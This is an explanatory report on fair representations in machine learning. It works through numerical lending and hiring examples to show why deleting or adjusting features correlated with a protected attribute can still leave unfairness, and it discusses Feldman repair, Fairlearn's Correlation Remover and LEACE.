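# Fair representations: hiding group membership in data before classification, and why unfairness can remain

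## What it means to hide a protected attribute before classification

A fair representation is a transformed version of data about people, built so that nobody can read a protected attribute such as sex or race from it while the rest stays useful for prediction. Researchers developed the technique in machine learning, where computers derive decision rules from past cases, with decisions such as lending and university admission in mind. For example, a bank may have to score loan applicants from two groups without letting group membership count. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 makes it unlawful for a creditor to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. The bank could delete the group column and score people on the remaining data. With a fair representation, the bank, or someone acting for it, also alters the remaining data before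 training a classifier, the program that sorts applicants into approvals and rejections.

Whether the resulting representation is fair depends on the measure used. A representation can satisfy one common measure of fairness exactly and badly violate another, so this report explains the measures before the methods.

### Measures of fairness on one table of applicants

X stands for an applicant's features, such as income, payment history and postcode. S is the protected attribute, a characteristic that should not unduly shape the decision. Y is the true outcome, which equals 1 if the applicant is qualified, meaning they would repay. Ŷ is the bank's decision, which equals 1 if the bank approves the applicant. A feature is a proxy if someone can partly infer S from it. For example, postcode can be a proxy for race in a segregated city. A combination of features can be a proxy even when each one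 alone reveals very little about S.

The table shows an invented case with 16 applicants in each group. A scoring model gives each applicant a score of either 0.75 or 0.25, and the bank approves those who score 0.75.

| Group | Score | Decision | Applicants | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | approve | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.25 | reject | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.75 | approve | 4 | 3 | 1 |
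| B | 0.25 | reject | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The base rate, P(Y=1) within a group, is the share of the group that is qualified. It is 10 of 16 in group A (62.5%) and 6 of 16 in group B (37.5%). The selection rate, P(Ŷ=1) within a group, is the share that the bank approves. It is 12 of 16 in A (75%) and 4 of 16 in B (25%). The true positive rate is the share of a group's qualified members that the bank approves, which is 9 of 10 in A and 3 of 6 in B. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified members that the bank approves, which is 3 of 6 in A and 1 of 10 in B.

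Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means equal selection rates across groups. The bank's rates differ by 50 percentage points. This is stricter than the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators apply to hiring, as Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) note in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Under the four-fifths rule, every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. That rule covers employment, but the bank would also fail it if it applied to lending, because group B's rate is a third of group A's.

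Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, partly because demographic parity can rule out even perfect predictions. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 16 people who will repay, ten from A and six from B, and so violate demographic parity. To equalize its selection rates, it would have to make at least four wrong decisions. The same bank satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. The real bank does not, because its true positive rates are 90% and 50% and its false positive rates are 50% and 10%.

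Calibration means that a given score carries the same chance of being qualified in every group. The bank's scores are perfectly calibrated. Among people who score 0.75, nine of twelve in A and three of four in B are qualified, which is three quarters of each group. Among people who score 0.25, one quarter of each group is qualified. The bank can therefore say that its scores mean the same thing in both groups, while qualified applicants from B can reply that it turned down half of them and only a tenth of the qualified applicants from A. Both claims are true, and this conflict is hard to avoid when base rates differ, as a later section explains.

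### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Researchers usually group the remedies by when they act. Post-processing comes last and adjusts the output of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues equalize error rates this way, using a separate and sometimes randomized score threshold for each group. In the table, the bank could equalize the selection rates by also approving eight of the twelve low scorers in B, chosen at random. The method requires no retraining and works on any model, including one that the bank bought and cannot inspect. But the bank has to look up each applicant's group when it decides, which is hard to reconcile with its orders. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reports this as a common objection.

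In-processing methods act during training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that the model minimizes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, says these methods achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness in most cases, since they optimize both at once. However, they require changes to the model itself. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes them as computationally demanding and specific to one kind of model.

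Pre-processing changes the data before the classifier is trained. Some methods edit past outcomes. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a teaching text, walks through one that flips the labels of borderline cases to try to give both groups the same base rate. Fair representations are also a form of pre-processing, but they alter the features. An encoder, a function learned from data, turns each person's X into a representation Z, and the classifier receives Z in place of X. The bank can then train any kind of model on Z. Whoever trains the encoder still needs the group column S for the people in the training data, in order to find its traces in the other features.

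The boundary between pre-processing and in-processing is not sharp. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trains the encoder and classifier together, which resembles in-processing, but applies the fairness penalty to the representation Z. When the encoder is trained matters little for the argument below, because a constraint on Z applies to every later use of Z.

### One party transforms, others classify

A bank that builds its own classifier could constrain it directly. The case for changing the data instead is stronger when one party holds the records and another makes the decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes a data owner, whom people trust with their records, from a vendor, who wants to classify those people and need not be trusted. The owner transforms the data and gives the vendor only the result.

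McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, add a regulator. The data producer reports fairness guarantees to the regulator and tells the data user how useful the cleaned data will be. The producer needs X and S but not Y, so it can clean the data without knowing which loans went bad. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish an indifferent vendor, who maximizes accuracy without regard to who is harmed, from an adversarial vendor, who tries to discriminate. A representation that defeats the adversarial vendor also limits the indifferent one, who will not discriminate more than a vendor who is trying to. The same Z can also serve several data users. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) states the goal of demographic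 parity across many later tasks and models at once.

The arrangement amounts to a chain, X → Z → Ŷ. The encoder makes Z from X, and the vendor makes Ŷ from Z and nothing else. Suppose now that Z is independent of S, so that each value of Z is equally common in both groups. Then for either group s and any decision rule whatever,

P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = Σ_z P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z) · P(Z=z | S=s)

= Σ_z P(Ŷ=1 | Z=z) · P(Z=z) = P(Ŷ=1).

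The first line holds because the decision depends only on Z, so the group makes no further difference once Z is known. The second line uses the independence of Z and S. The result no longer contains the group s, so the selection rate is the same for every group, which is demographic parity. This holds whatever the vendor's skill or motives. Barocas and colleagues present it as a consequence of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which no computation on Z can produce information about S that Z did not already contain. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) points out that privacy researchers call the independence of Z and S perfect secrecy.

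The proof no longer applies if the vendor's decisions use anything besides Z, such as applicants' postcodes bought from another source. Exact independence is also a strict requirement, but the guarantee weakens gradually as Z departs from it. Madras and colleagues show that, for any classifier on Z, the gap in selection rates is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. This distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. In the table, if the score itself is treated as Z, a score of 0.75 has probability 0.75 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The distance is therefore 0.5, and the bank's gap of 50 points equals this maximum.

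If Z is independent of S, decisions based only on Z satisfy demographic parity, but their error rates can still differ between groups. Suppose an encoder replaces the scores in the table with a code, 1 or 0. Eight people from each group receive code 1, so the code doesn't help anyone guess a person's group. In A all eight are qualified; in B four are qualified and four are not. Across both groups, 12 of the 16 people with code 1 would repay, against 4 of the 16 with code 0, so a sensible bank that sees only the code will approve everyone with a 1 and reject everyone with a 0. It makes 24 correct decisions out of 32, as many as before, and selection rates are now 50% in both groups. But the false positive rate is zero in A and 40% in B, and the true positive rates are 80% and 67%. These rates differ because the code predicts repayment better in A than in B, which independence does not prevent.

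This can happen without anyone intending it. Hardt and colleagues note that it can occur when there is little training data for one group, so that the classifier selects well in the other group and almost at random in that one. Barocas and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with real credit data on 174,047 people, published by the US Federal Reserve. They chose score thresholds that maximized the lender's profit while equalizing acceptance rates across four racial groups. Even with equal acceptance rates, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers. The exact ratio should not be given much weight, because they assumed that a lender loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one.

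A designer who cares about error rates can instead require Z to be independent of S among the qualified and, separately, among the unqualified. Applying the same two-line argument within each class then gives equalized odds. *Deep Fair Learning* offers both versions and notes that they differ when outcome frequencies differ between groups. Most work on hiding the group aims for plain independence, and this section and those that follow use "hiding" in that sense unless otherwise stated.

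### From a fair mapping to a learned one

Dwork and colleagues (2012) started from a newspaper report about credit cards. An advertising network tracked visitors to websites and sorted them into 66 categories, including "White Picket Fences", and Capital One used a visitor's category to choose which card to show. This raised the concern of steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers toward worse offers. Dwork and colleagues call the network the data owner and Capital One the vendor.

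Their remedy did not begin with parity. It began with the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, now known as individual fairness. The owner assigns each person x to a category at random, with probabilities M(x), subject to the condition

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

Here d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how different their probabilities are. If D is total variation distance, two applicants at distance 0.1 can differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of being assigned to any category. A linear program finds the mapping that minimizes the vendor's loss while satisfying the condition. The protection holds however the vendor uses the categories afterwards.

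Dwork and colleagues did not rely on parity alone, because a firm could satisfy it and still discriminate. The firm could interview plenty of minority candidates, deliberately choose unqualified ones, and later cite their failure as grounds for not interviewing more. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) notes that statistical measures of this kind protect only the "average" members of a group. Dwork and colleagues still kept parity because it blocks discrimination by proxy. They proved that their similarity condition guarantees parity when the two groups are close together under d. When the groups are far apart, imposing both requirements in full can force the owner to treat everybody alike, which is fair in a sense but useless to a lender. For that case, they proposed requiring parity and keeping the similarity condition within each group, but relaxing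 it between groups.

The weak point is the distance measure d. Someone has to specify how alike every pair of applicants are as credit risks, and when the two come from different groups, that is close to the question in dispute. Dwork and colleagues called the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework and hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues, including Dwork, objected that this partly reduces fair classification to the problem of finding a fair distance. They added that the 2012 mapping covered only a fixed set of people and had no procedure for new applicants. Their version learned the mapping from data, together with a restricted form of the distance, and could encode people who were not in the training set.

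## Why deleting the attribute and its correlated features is not enough

A bank would not need to learn an encoder, which takes data and expertise, if it could hide group membership by deleting columns. The simplest approach, known as fairness through unawareness, deletes the protected attribute S and trains a classifier on everything else. A classifier that does not take S as an input is called a group-blind rule. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (Morse, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach as the one organizations use most often. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) distinguishes it from suppression, which also deletes the features that correlate highly with S.

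Deleting only the group attribute (unawareness) usually leaves plenty of information about the group in the data. Deleting its correlated features as well (suppression) leaves less, but often more than users expect, and it also removes information about who is qualified.

### Dropping the attribute alone

Amazon once built a recruiting tool from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. As Morse and colleagues recount, the model learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women" or came from graduates of all-women's colleges. Deleting a column for sex could not have prevented this, because the text of the résumés still identified many of the women.

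In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) tested unawareness on five public datasets covering US census incomes, reoffending in a Florida county, German credit, Taiwanese credit card defaults and heart disease. The datasets ranged from 297 to 48,842 people. They used logistic regression, a standard method that scores each person by a weighted sum of features, and removed the protected column from both the training and test data. They measured the gap between groups in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They reported "almost no change in bias metrics" but gave no before-and-after figures.

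Chakraborty and colleagues had suspected that proxies caused the bias. After checking the correlations between attributes, they concluded that it came from the labels, the recorded outcomes the model learns from. In their view, people or earlier algorithms had judged some members of these groups unfairly, and the model copied those judgments. This explanation fits some of the datasets better than others. The census label, for instance, records whether someone earned more than $50,000, which may reflect unfair pay but is not an assessor's judgment of that person.

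Biased labels and proxies can both contribute to the same unfairness. If the remaining features, taken together, were independent of S, the proof in the previous section would apply with X in place of Z, and any group-blind rule would select both groups at the same rate, however biased its training labels. So if a group-blind model selects men and women at different rates, its other inputs must contain information about sex. Error rates, which Chakraborty and colleagues measured, can differ even without proxies. Their test therefore shows that unawareness did little, but not how much of the remaining unfairness came from biased labels and how much from proxies.

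Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, varied the two causes separately, keeping the protected attribute out of the inputs throughout. To create biased labels, they relabelled some successful members of the disadvantaged group in the training data as unsuccessful, then tested the model on unaltered data. To measure proxies, they trained a second classifier to predict S from all the other features and scored it by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

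In the 1994 census data, the AUC for predicting sex from the other features was 0.93. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, and when they relabelled all of them it reached 55. In a more recent US survey on employment, the AUC for predicting race was only 0.68. Relabelling a fifth of the employed non-white people left the gap at 5 points, and relabelling all of them raised it to 9. The model was not given the protected attribute in either case, but it reproduced the bias in the labels much more fully where other features predicted group membership better.

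A newer test of unawareness found small changes rather than almost none. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) dropped S from six datasets, three of which Chakraborty and colleagues had also used. The gap in true positive rates narrowed by 2 to 9 points in five of the six datasets. It widened by 5 points in the sixth, the heart disease data, but that dataset covers only 297 people, so the change could easily be noise.

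### What a correlation cut-off lets through

Suppression needs a rule for which features to delete. Morse and colleagues suggest treating a feature with caution, or as if it were protected, when its correlation with a protected attribute is above about 0.5. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites research on lenders, which often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". A stricter bank might delete every feature whose correlation is above 0.3.

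That would not be strict enough if the data contain many weak proxies. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the bank has 25 yes/no features, each of which matches a person's group 60% of the time. For example, a "yes" might point to group A and a "no" to group B. With groups of equal size, the correlation is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The bank keeps all 25 features. Suppose also that they are conditionally independent, meaning that within each group, one feature gives no information about another. Someone who wants to know a person's group can count which way most of the features point. The chance that the majority is right is

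Σ_{k=13}^{25} C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 features match. With 101 such features, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The evidence grows quickly because each feature multiplies or divides the odds. Before looking at any feature, the odds that a person belongs to A are 1 to 1. Each feature that points to A multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each that points to B divides them by 1.5. If 15 features point to A and 10 to B, the odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1. Lowering the cut-off may not prevent this, because about a hundred features with a correlation of 0.1 each predict the group as well as these 25, and some lenders have far more columns than that.

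Real features overlap, so this arithmetic is a best case for the person guessing. If the 25 features were all copies of one another, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) examined how much weak proxies reveal when combined in real data. They withheld age and income from US census records and from an international survey of people's values, and fed the rest into a self-organizing map, which arranges records on a grid so that similar ones are close together and is not trained to predict anything. They note that in data like these, a sensitive attribute correlates weakly with many features. Even so, one coordinate derived from the map had a correlation of up to 0.85 with a withheld attribute. Five more common techniques reached 0.44 at most, so an auditor using one of those would have greatly underestimated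 the problem.

Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, argues that proxies become easy to obtain as firms keep adding data, and gives an example from New York. In 2015, Noah Deneau wondered whether anonymized taxi records could identify devout Muslim drivers, so he searched for drivers who tended to be inactive at the five daily prayer times. Pausing at those times every day is evidence of a driver's religion, even though a single pause is not. He quickly found four drivers who seemed to fit, but the records could not confirm that he was right.

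A feature can also have a low correlation with group membership even if it reveals the group of a few people with certainty, because a correlation averages over everybody. Suppose that half of a firm's applicants are women, and that 5% of the women and none of the men attended a women's college. The correlation between this feature and sex is only 0.16, so the feature falls below the cut-off and stays in the data, although everyone who has it is a woman. Sharma describes the general form of this case and recommends testing a feature by its most revealing value. This test would catch the women's college feature, but it still examines one feature at a time.

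Some features reveal group membership S only in combination. For example, suppose we toss two fair coins for each applicant and assign the applicant to group A if the coins match and to group B if they differ, so that S is the exclusive-or of the two coins. Knowing that the first coin is heads leaves the chance of group A at 50%, because the second coin is still equally likely to match or not. The same is true of the second coin. Each coin therefore has exactly zero correlation with S, even though the two together determine it.

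Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, use this structure to prove part of their Theorem 3. Their example has eight people and two features, f₁ and f₂:

| Group | f₁ | f₂ | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | person 1 | person 5 |
| A | 0 | 0 | person 2 | person 6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | person 3 | person 7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | person 4 | person 8 |

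A vendor who sees only f₁ cannot discriminate. If it approves everyone with f₁ = 1, it approves one of the two qualified people and one of the two unqualified people in each group. The same holds for f₂. A vendor who sees both features can approve only the people whose two values match, which means everyone in A and nobody in B. Lechner and colleagues measure unfairness as the average of the gaps between the groups in true and false positive rates. The highest unfairness a vendor can cause is 0 with either feature alone and 1, the measure's maximum, with both.

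A table of correlations between each feature and S cannot detect features that reveal S only in combination, however low the bank sets its cut-off. Lechner and colleagues note that this follows from a basic fact of probability, which is that every pair of variables in a set can be independent even when the set as a whole is not. Real features will rarely behave as neatly as the coins, and the theorem does not show how often they come close. But it does mean a bank has to test the features jointly before it can claim to have hidden group membership.

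### The effect of deleting one feature depends on the others

Policymakers sometimes debate individual features. Lechner and colleagues mention "ban the box" rules, which prohibit employers from using criminal history in hiring. Their Theorem 2 implies that there is no general answer to whether such a feature makes decisions more or less fair, because deleting the same feature can reduce unfairness when decisions also use one set of other features and increase it when they use another.

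The theorem assumes a vendor who only minimizes errors, and it covers any feature that meets two conditions. First, the feature must leave doubt about both group and outcome, so at least two of its values must each occur among both the qualified and the unqualified members of every group. Second, it must not single anyone out, so each combination of feature value, group and outcome must contain either nobody or at least two people. For every such feature, there is a population and two sets of other features such that deleting the feature has opposite effects depending on which set the vendor also uses.

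An example with twelve applicants shows how this can happen. Each applicant can stand for several identical people, so that the second condition holds. In group A, applicants 1 to 3 are qualified and 7 to 9 are not. In group B, applicants 4 to 6 are qualified and 10 to 12 are not. The feature f equals 1 for applicants 1, 5, 8 and 12, which is one in three of the qualified and one in three of the unqualified in each group. So f alone gives no information about group or outcome, and it would pass any test for correlation with either.

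People with the same values on every feature a classifier receives form a cell, and the classifier has to treat them alike. To minimize errors, it accepts a cell if most of its members are qualified. It therefore makes errors only in cells that contain both qualified and unqualified people. Most cells here are not mixed in this way, and which ones are depends on the other features.

| Mixed cells without f | False positive rates with f | False positive rates without f |
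|---|---|---|
| {2, 3, 12} and {4, 6, 7} | A: 1/3, B: 0 | A: 1/3, B: 1/3 |
| {4, 6, 12} | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1/3 |

In the first row, the classifier without f accepts both mixed cells, since two of the three people in each are qualified. It therefore accepts one unqualified person from each group, number 12 from B and number 7 from A. Restoring f separates number 12 from numbers 2 and 3, so the classifier rejects number 12, but f does not split the other cell, so the classifier still accepts number 7. Deleting f therefore makes the false positive rates equal. In the second row, the classifier with f makes no mistakes, so both false positive rates are zero. Deleting f puts number 12 back in a cell with two qualified people, so the classifier accepts number 12 and the rates become 0 in A and 1/3 in B.

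In both cases, deletion makes the classifier accept one more unqualified person, number 12, which lowers its accuracy. The change counts as fairer in the first case only because the classifier was already making a similar mistake in group A.

Monjezi and colleagues found a similar dependence in simulated data. They inferred causal graphs, which are diagrams of which features influence which, from the census records and generated new datasets from them. They could not infer whether sex influences occupation or the reverse, so they simulated both. With the first graph, dropping hours worked and marital status widened the gap in true positive rates by 15 points, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 13. With the second, every deletion they tried narrowed the gap. Dropping sex itself was also unpredictable, narrowing the gap by 13 points in one simulated dataset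 and widening it by 9 in another. Because they deliberately searched for contradictions of this kind, these figures indicate what can happen, not what is typical.

### What deletion throws away

The features that correlate with S are often the ones that predict the outcome. In the previous section's table of 32 applicants, three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B had the high score, so the correlation between score and group is 0.5. If the bank deleted every feature whose correlation with group was above 0.3, it would lose the score and have no feature left to base its decisions on. If it then approved 16 people at random, as many as before, it would on average approve half of the qualified and half of the unqualified applicants in each group, which satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

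However, qualified applicants from B gain nothing, because the bank was already approving half of them. The true positive rate in A falls from 90% to 50%, and the false positive rate in B rises from 10% to 50%. The groups are now equal because the bank can no longer recognize qualified applicants from either one, and it makes about 16 correct decisions instead of 24.

Lenders do not delete every feature that correlates with group membership. Sharma notes that practitioners have agreed to keep using credit scores even though the scores clearly differ between demographic groups. The length of someone's credit history is a harder case, since it helps to predict repayment but can also be a proxy for age. Morse and colleagues discuss a Xerox model that predicted which call-centre applicants would soon leave, partly from commuting distance, which correlated highly with poverty. They suggest that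 the company could have deleted the distance and made up for the lost accuracy by asking why some candidates had long commutes and collecting data on those causes.

A feature that looks useless on its own can also be valuable in combination with another. Suppose the two coins determine who is qualified instead of who is in which group, so that people with matching coins will repay and the rest will not. Neither coin alone helps predict repayment, so a bank might delete one, but with both it could make perfect decisions. Lechner and colleagues use an example of this form for their Theorem 4, which concerns a decision maker who is trying to be both fair and accurate. Adding the second feature takes this decision maker from guessing to perfect accuracy, with no gap in error rates.

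Even S can help to identify qualified people. Wu and colleagues retell an example from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the general population the reverse is true. Suppose a firm has 80 applicants from the majority and 20 from the minority, half of each group is talented, and everyone follows this pattern. Of the 50 finance applicants, 40 are talented majority members and 10 are untalented minority members. A firm that ignores group membership sees that 80% of finance applicants are talented, compared with 20% of science and engineering applicants, and hires from finance.

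The firm hires half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it hires every talented applicant from the majority and none from the minority. Half of each group studies finance, so field of study is uncorrelated with S and suppression would not have helped. Real patterns are less stark, but when a feature means different things in different groups, a group-blind rule tends to apply the majority's pattern to everyone.

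### How far the case for deletion holds

Deletion is still attractive because it is simple and anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs. A bank that only drops S does not need to collect it, although suppression requires S to compute the correlations. Deletion also ends explicit use of the attribute, which matters legally. Sharma explains that US antidiscrimination law recognizes two kinds of harm. Disparate treatment means using protected attributes, or by some arguments their proxies, to make decisions. Disparate impact means that a process which looks neutral produces unequal outcomes. Dropping S prevents the most obvious form of disparate treatment but does not deal with proxies, which is why *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) judges it generally insufficient.

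Deleting a feature never gives a vendor who wants to discriminate more power to do so. The first part of Lechner and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that adding a feature never reduces the worst unfairness that such a vendor can achieve. The vendor could always ignore the new feature and do what it would have done without it. By the same reasoning, deletion never gives more options to a vendor who is trying to be fair. The vendor in the example of the twelve applicants cares only about accuracy, and for that vendor deletion can increase or reduce unfairness.

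Deletion works best when a few features carry most of the information about S. Ceccon and colleagues removed the single feature most correlated with the protected attribute from each of two datasets. In the census data, the protected attribute was marital status, which the other features predicted almost perfectly before the removal (AUC 0.99). Removing the feature greatly reduced the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. In the employment survey, where the other features predicted race only weakly, the removal made almost no difference.

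Morse and colleagues would accept unawareness only with strong evidence that the remaining features do not correlate with protected attributes, which they say is "seldom, if ever, true". The examples above show that the standard should be stricter, so that even a model using all the remaining features at once cannot predict S. Ceccon and colleagues came close to this in another experiment. They deleted the most correlated feature, retrained the classifier that predicts S, and repeated this until it did no better than chance. For tabular data they used logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each feature and so would catch many weak proxies but not a pair of matching coins. The result of such a test also applies only to the population that supplied the data.

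A bank that deletes features until group membership can't be predicted from the rest may have few useful ones left. For example, the length of a credit history contains information about both age and repayment, so deleting it removes both kinds of information.

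## Removing correlation by adjusting features instead of deleting them

A bank can adjust the recorded lengths of applicants' credit histories so that they no longer correlate with age, instead of deleting that column. Several methods do this, and they differ in how much of the link to the protected attribute S they remove. One adjusts each feature separately so that its whole distribution is the same in every group. Others adjust all features together but match only the groups' averages.

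### Repairing one feature at a time

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, replace each person's value with one based on their rank within their own group. They illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they have the same rank. The repair gives both of them 625, the midpoint of their two scores. Doing this at every rank gives both groups the same distribution, with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

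In symbols, let F_s(x) be the share of group s with a value of at most x. The repaired value is

x̄ = F_M⁻¹(F_s(x)),

where F_M⁻¹(u) is the median, across groups, of the values at rank u. Feldman and colleagues prove that no other common distribution requires less total movement of the groups' values. After the repair, the feature is independent of S, so a rule that uses only this feature selects every group at the same rate. The order within each group stays the same, so a college can still prefer stronger applicants to weaker ones from the same group.

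Whether the repair is an improvement depends on why the scores differ. If the test understates men's ability, the repair may correct the error. If a given score predicts success at college equally well for everyone, the repair treats a man with 500 and a woman with 750 as equals even though the woman is more likely to succeed, and the college will make more mistakes. Feldman and colleagues leave the recorded outcomes Y unchanged. They say lower accuracy may be desirable where the old accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination.

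Because the repair does not change the outcomes Y, any bias in them stays in the training data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a benchmark, found that in US census records the disadvantaged group's rate of high incomes was 36% of the other group's, both before and after the repair.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. Feldman and colleagues averaged a classifier's accuracy on people with good outcomes and its accuracy on people with bad outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. Full repair by sex lowered this average from about 74% to 72% in the census data. Full repair by age in a German credit dataset lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. A lender can limit the loss by moving each value only part of the way to its repaired value, but then some of the link to S remains. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested this repair and two other pre-processing methods on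 synthetic data generated under privacy protection, and also found smaller gaps between groups but lower predictive performance.

The method works only on features with a natural order, so Feldman and colleagues had to drop unordered categories before testing it. It also misses group information that exists only in combinations of features, so the two matching coins from the previous section would pass through unchanged.

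The repair uses every person's group membership, including that of new applicants. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that this may create a legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the US Supreme Court found that doing so was disparate treatment. One way to avoid this problem is to rank people within another category that correlates with group membership. A Texas law, for example, admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas, and the school a person attended correlates with race.

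### Subtracting what the group predicts

A simpler approach uses linear regression. The Correlation Remover, a tool in the open-source software library Fairlearn, predicts each feature from S and keeps only the residual, which is the part that the prediction missed. For feature x_j,

x_j* = x_j − w_j (S − S̄),

where S̄ is the average of S and w_j is the slope that minimizes the squared error. With two groups, this shifts each group's values by a constant until the group means are equal. The tool then drops the column S, but it needs that column as an input for everyone whose data it adjusts. A setting called alpha lets the user mix the adjusted features with the original ones.

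In the earlier table of 32 loan applicants, the average score is 0.625 in group A and 0.375 in group B. The tool would subtract 0.125 from every score in A and add 0.125 to every score in B.

| Group | Original score | Adjusted score | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.625 | 12 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.875 | 4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.375 | 12 |

Both groups now average 0.5, and the correlation between score and group is zero. But no adjusted score occurs in both groups, so anyone who sees one can tell the applicant's group with certainty, whereas the original scores only partly revealed it. A bank that approves everyone above 0.5 also makes the same decisions as before.

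This case is extreme because the score takes only two values. With a finely graded feature such as income, the shifted distributions would overlap and reveal much less. Still, Fairlearn's user guide *Preprocessing* warns that a lack of correlation implies nothing about statistical dependence, and recommends the tool mainly for linear models.

### Equal group means with the least change

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that also makes the group means equal but applies the same transformation to everybody. It therefore needs S only for the data used to fit it. Its main use is on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image. The formula is

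r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

It works from right to left:

1. Subtract the overall mean E[X] from the person's features x.
2. Multiply by W, which "whitens" the data. This means rescaling and recombining the features so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the group means differ.
4. Multiply by W⁺, which converts that part back to the original units, and subtract it from x.

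For example, suppose two features are uncorrelated, with means of 0 and variances of 1, so whitening changes nothing. Group A's average is 0.3 higher than B's on the first feature and 0.4 higher on the second. The direction between the group means, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). A person with the values (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along this direction, so LEACE subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). After LEACE does the same for everyone, the two groups have equal means on both features.

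With two groups, LEACE removes one dimension from the data, no matter how many it has. This removes very little from an embedding with 768 dimensions, but it would remove all the information in the bank's single credit score by replacing every score with the average of 0.5.

Among all transformations of this linear form that make the group means equal, LEACE changes the data least in average squared distance. The transformed data has a property called linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of S achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. This holds because, with a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's mean. Since the groups have the same mean, they get the same average prediction,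 and guessing that constant for everyone is at least as good. The guarantee is exact only for the data used for fitting and approximate for new people.

*LEACE* reports a test on short biographies, in which a classifier predicted each person's profession from embeddings produced by the language model BERT. Erasing gender from the embeddings lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and narrowed the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on these embeddings, the gap widened to 0.158. A vendor who receives a fair representation trains a classifier on it, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure.

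### Why zero correlation is not independence

*LEACE* also proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for every linear predictor, but it uses the term unusually, to mean that groups have equal average scores rather than equal selection rates. Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates, because a classifier compares each score with a cut-off, and groups with the same average can have different shares above it. *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning* (De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the result as if it guaranteed demographic parity for every linear classifier.

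Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. Its correlation with S is zero, so the Correlation Remover and LEACE would both leave it unchanged. But if a bank approves all applicants with a value above 2, it approves 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. If the groups are equally large, about 87% of the people it approves come from the second group.

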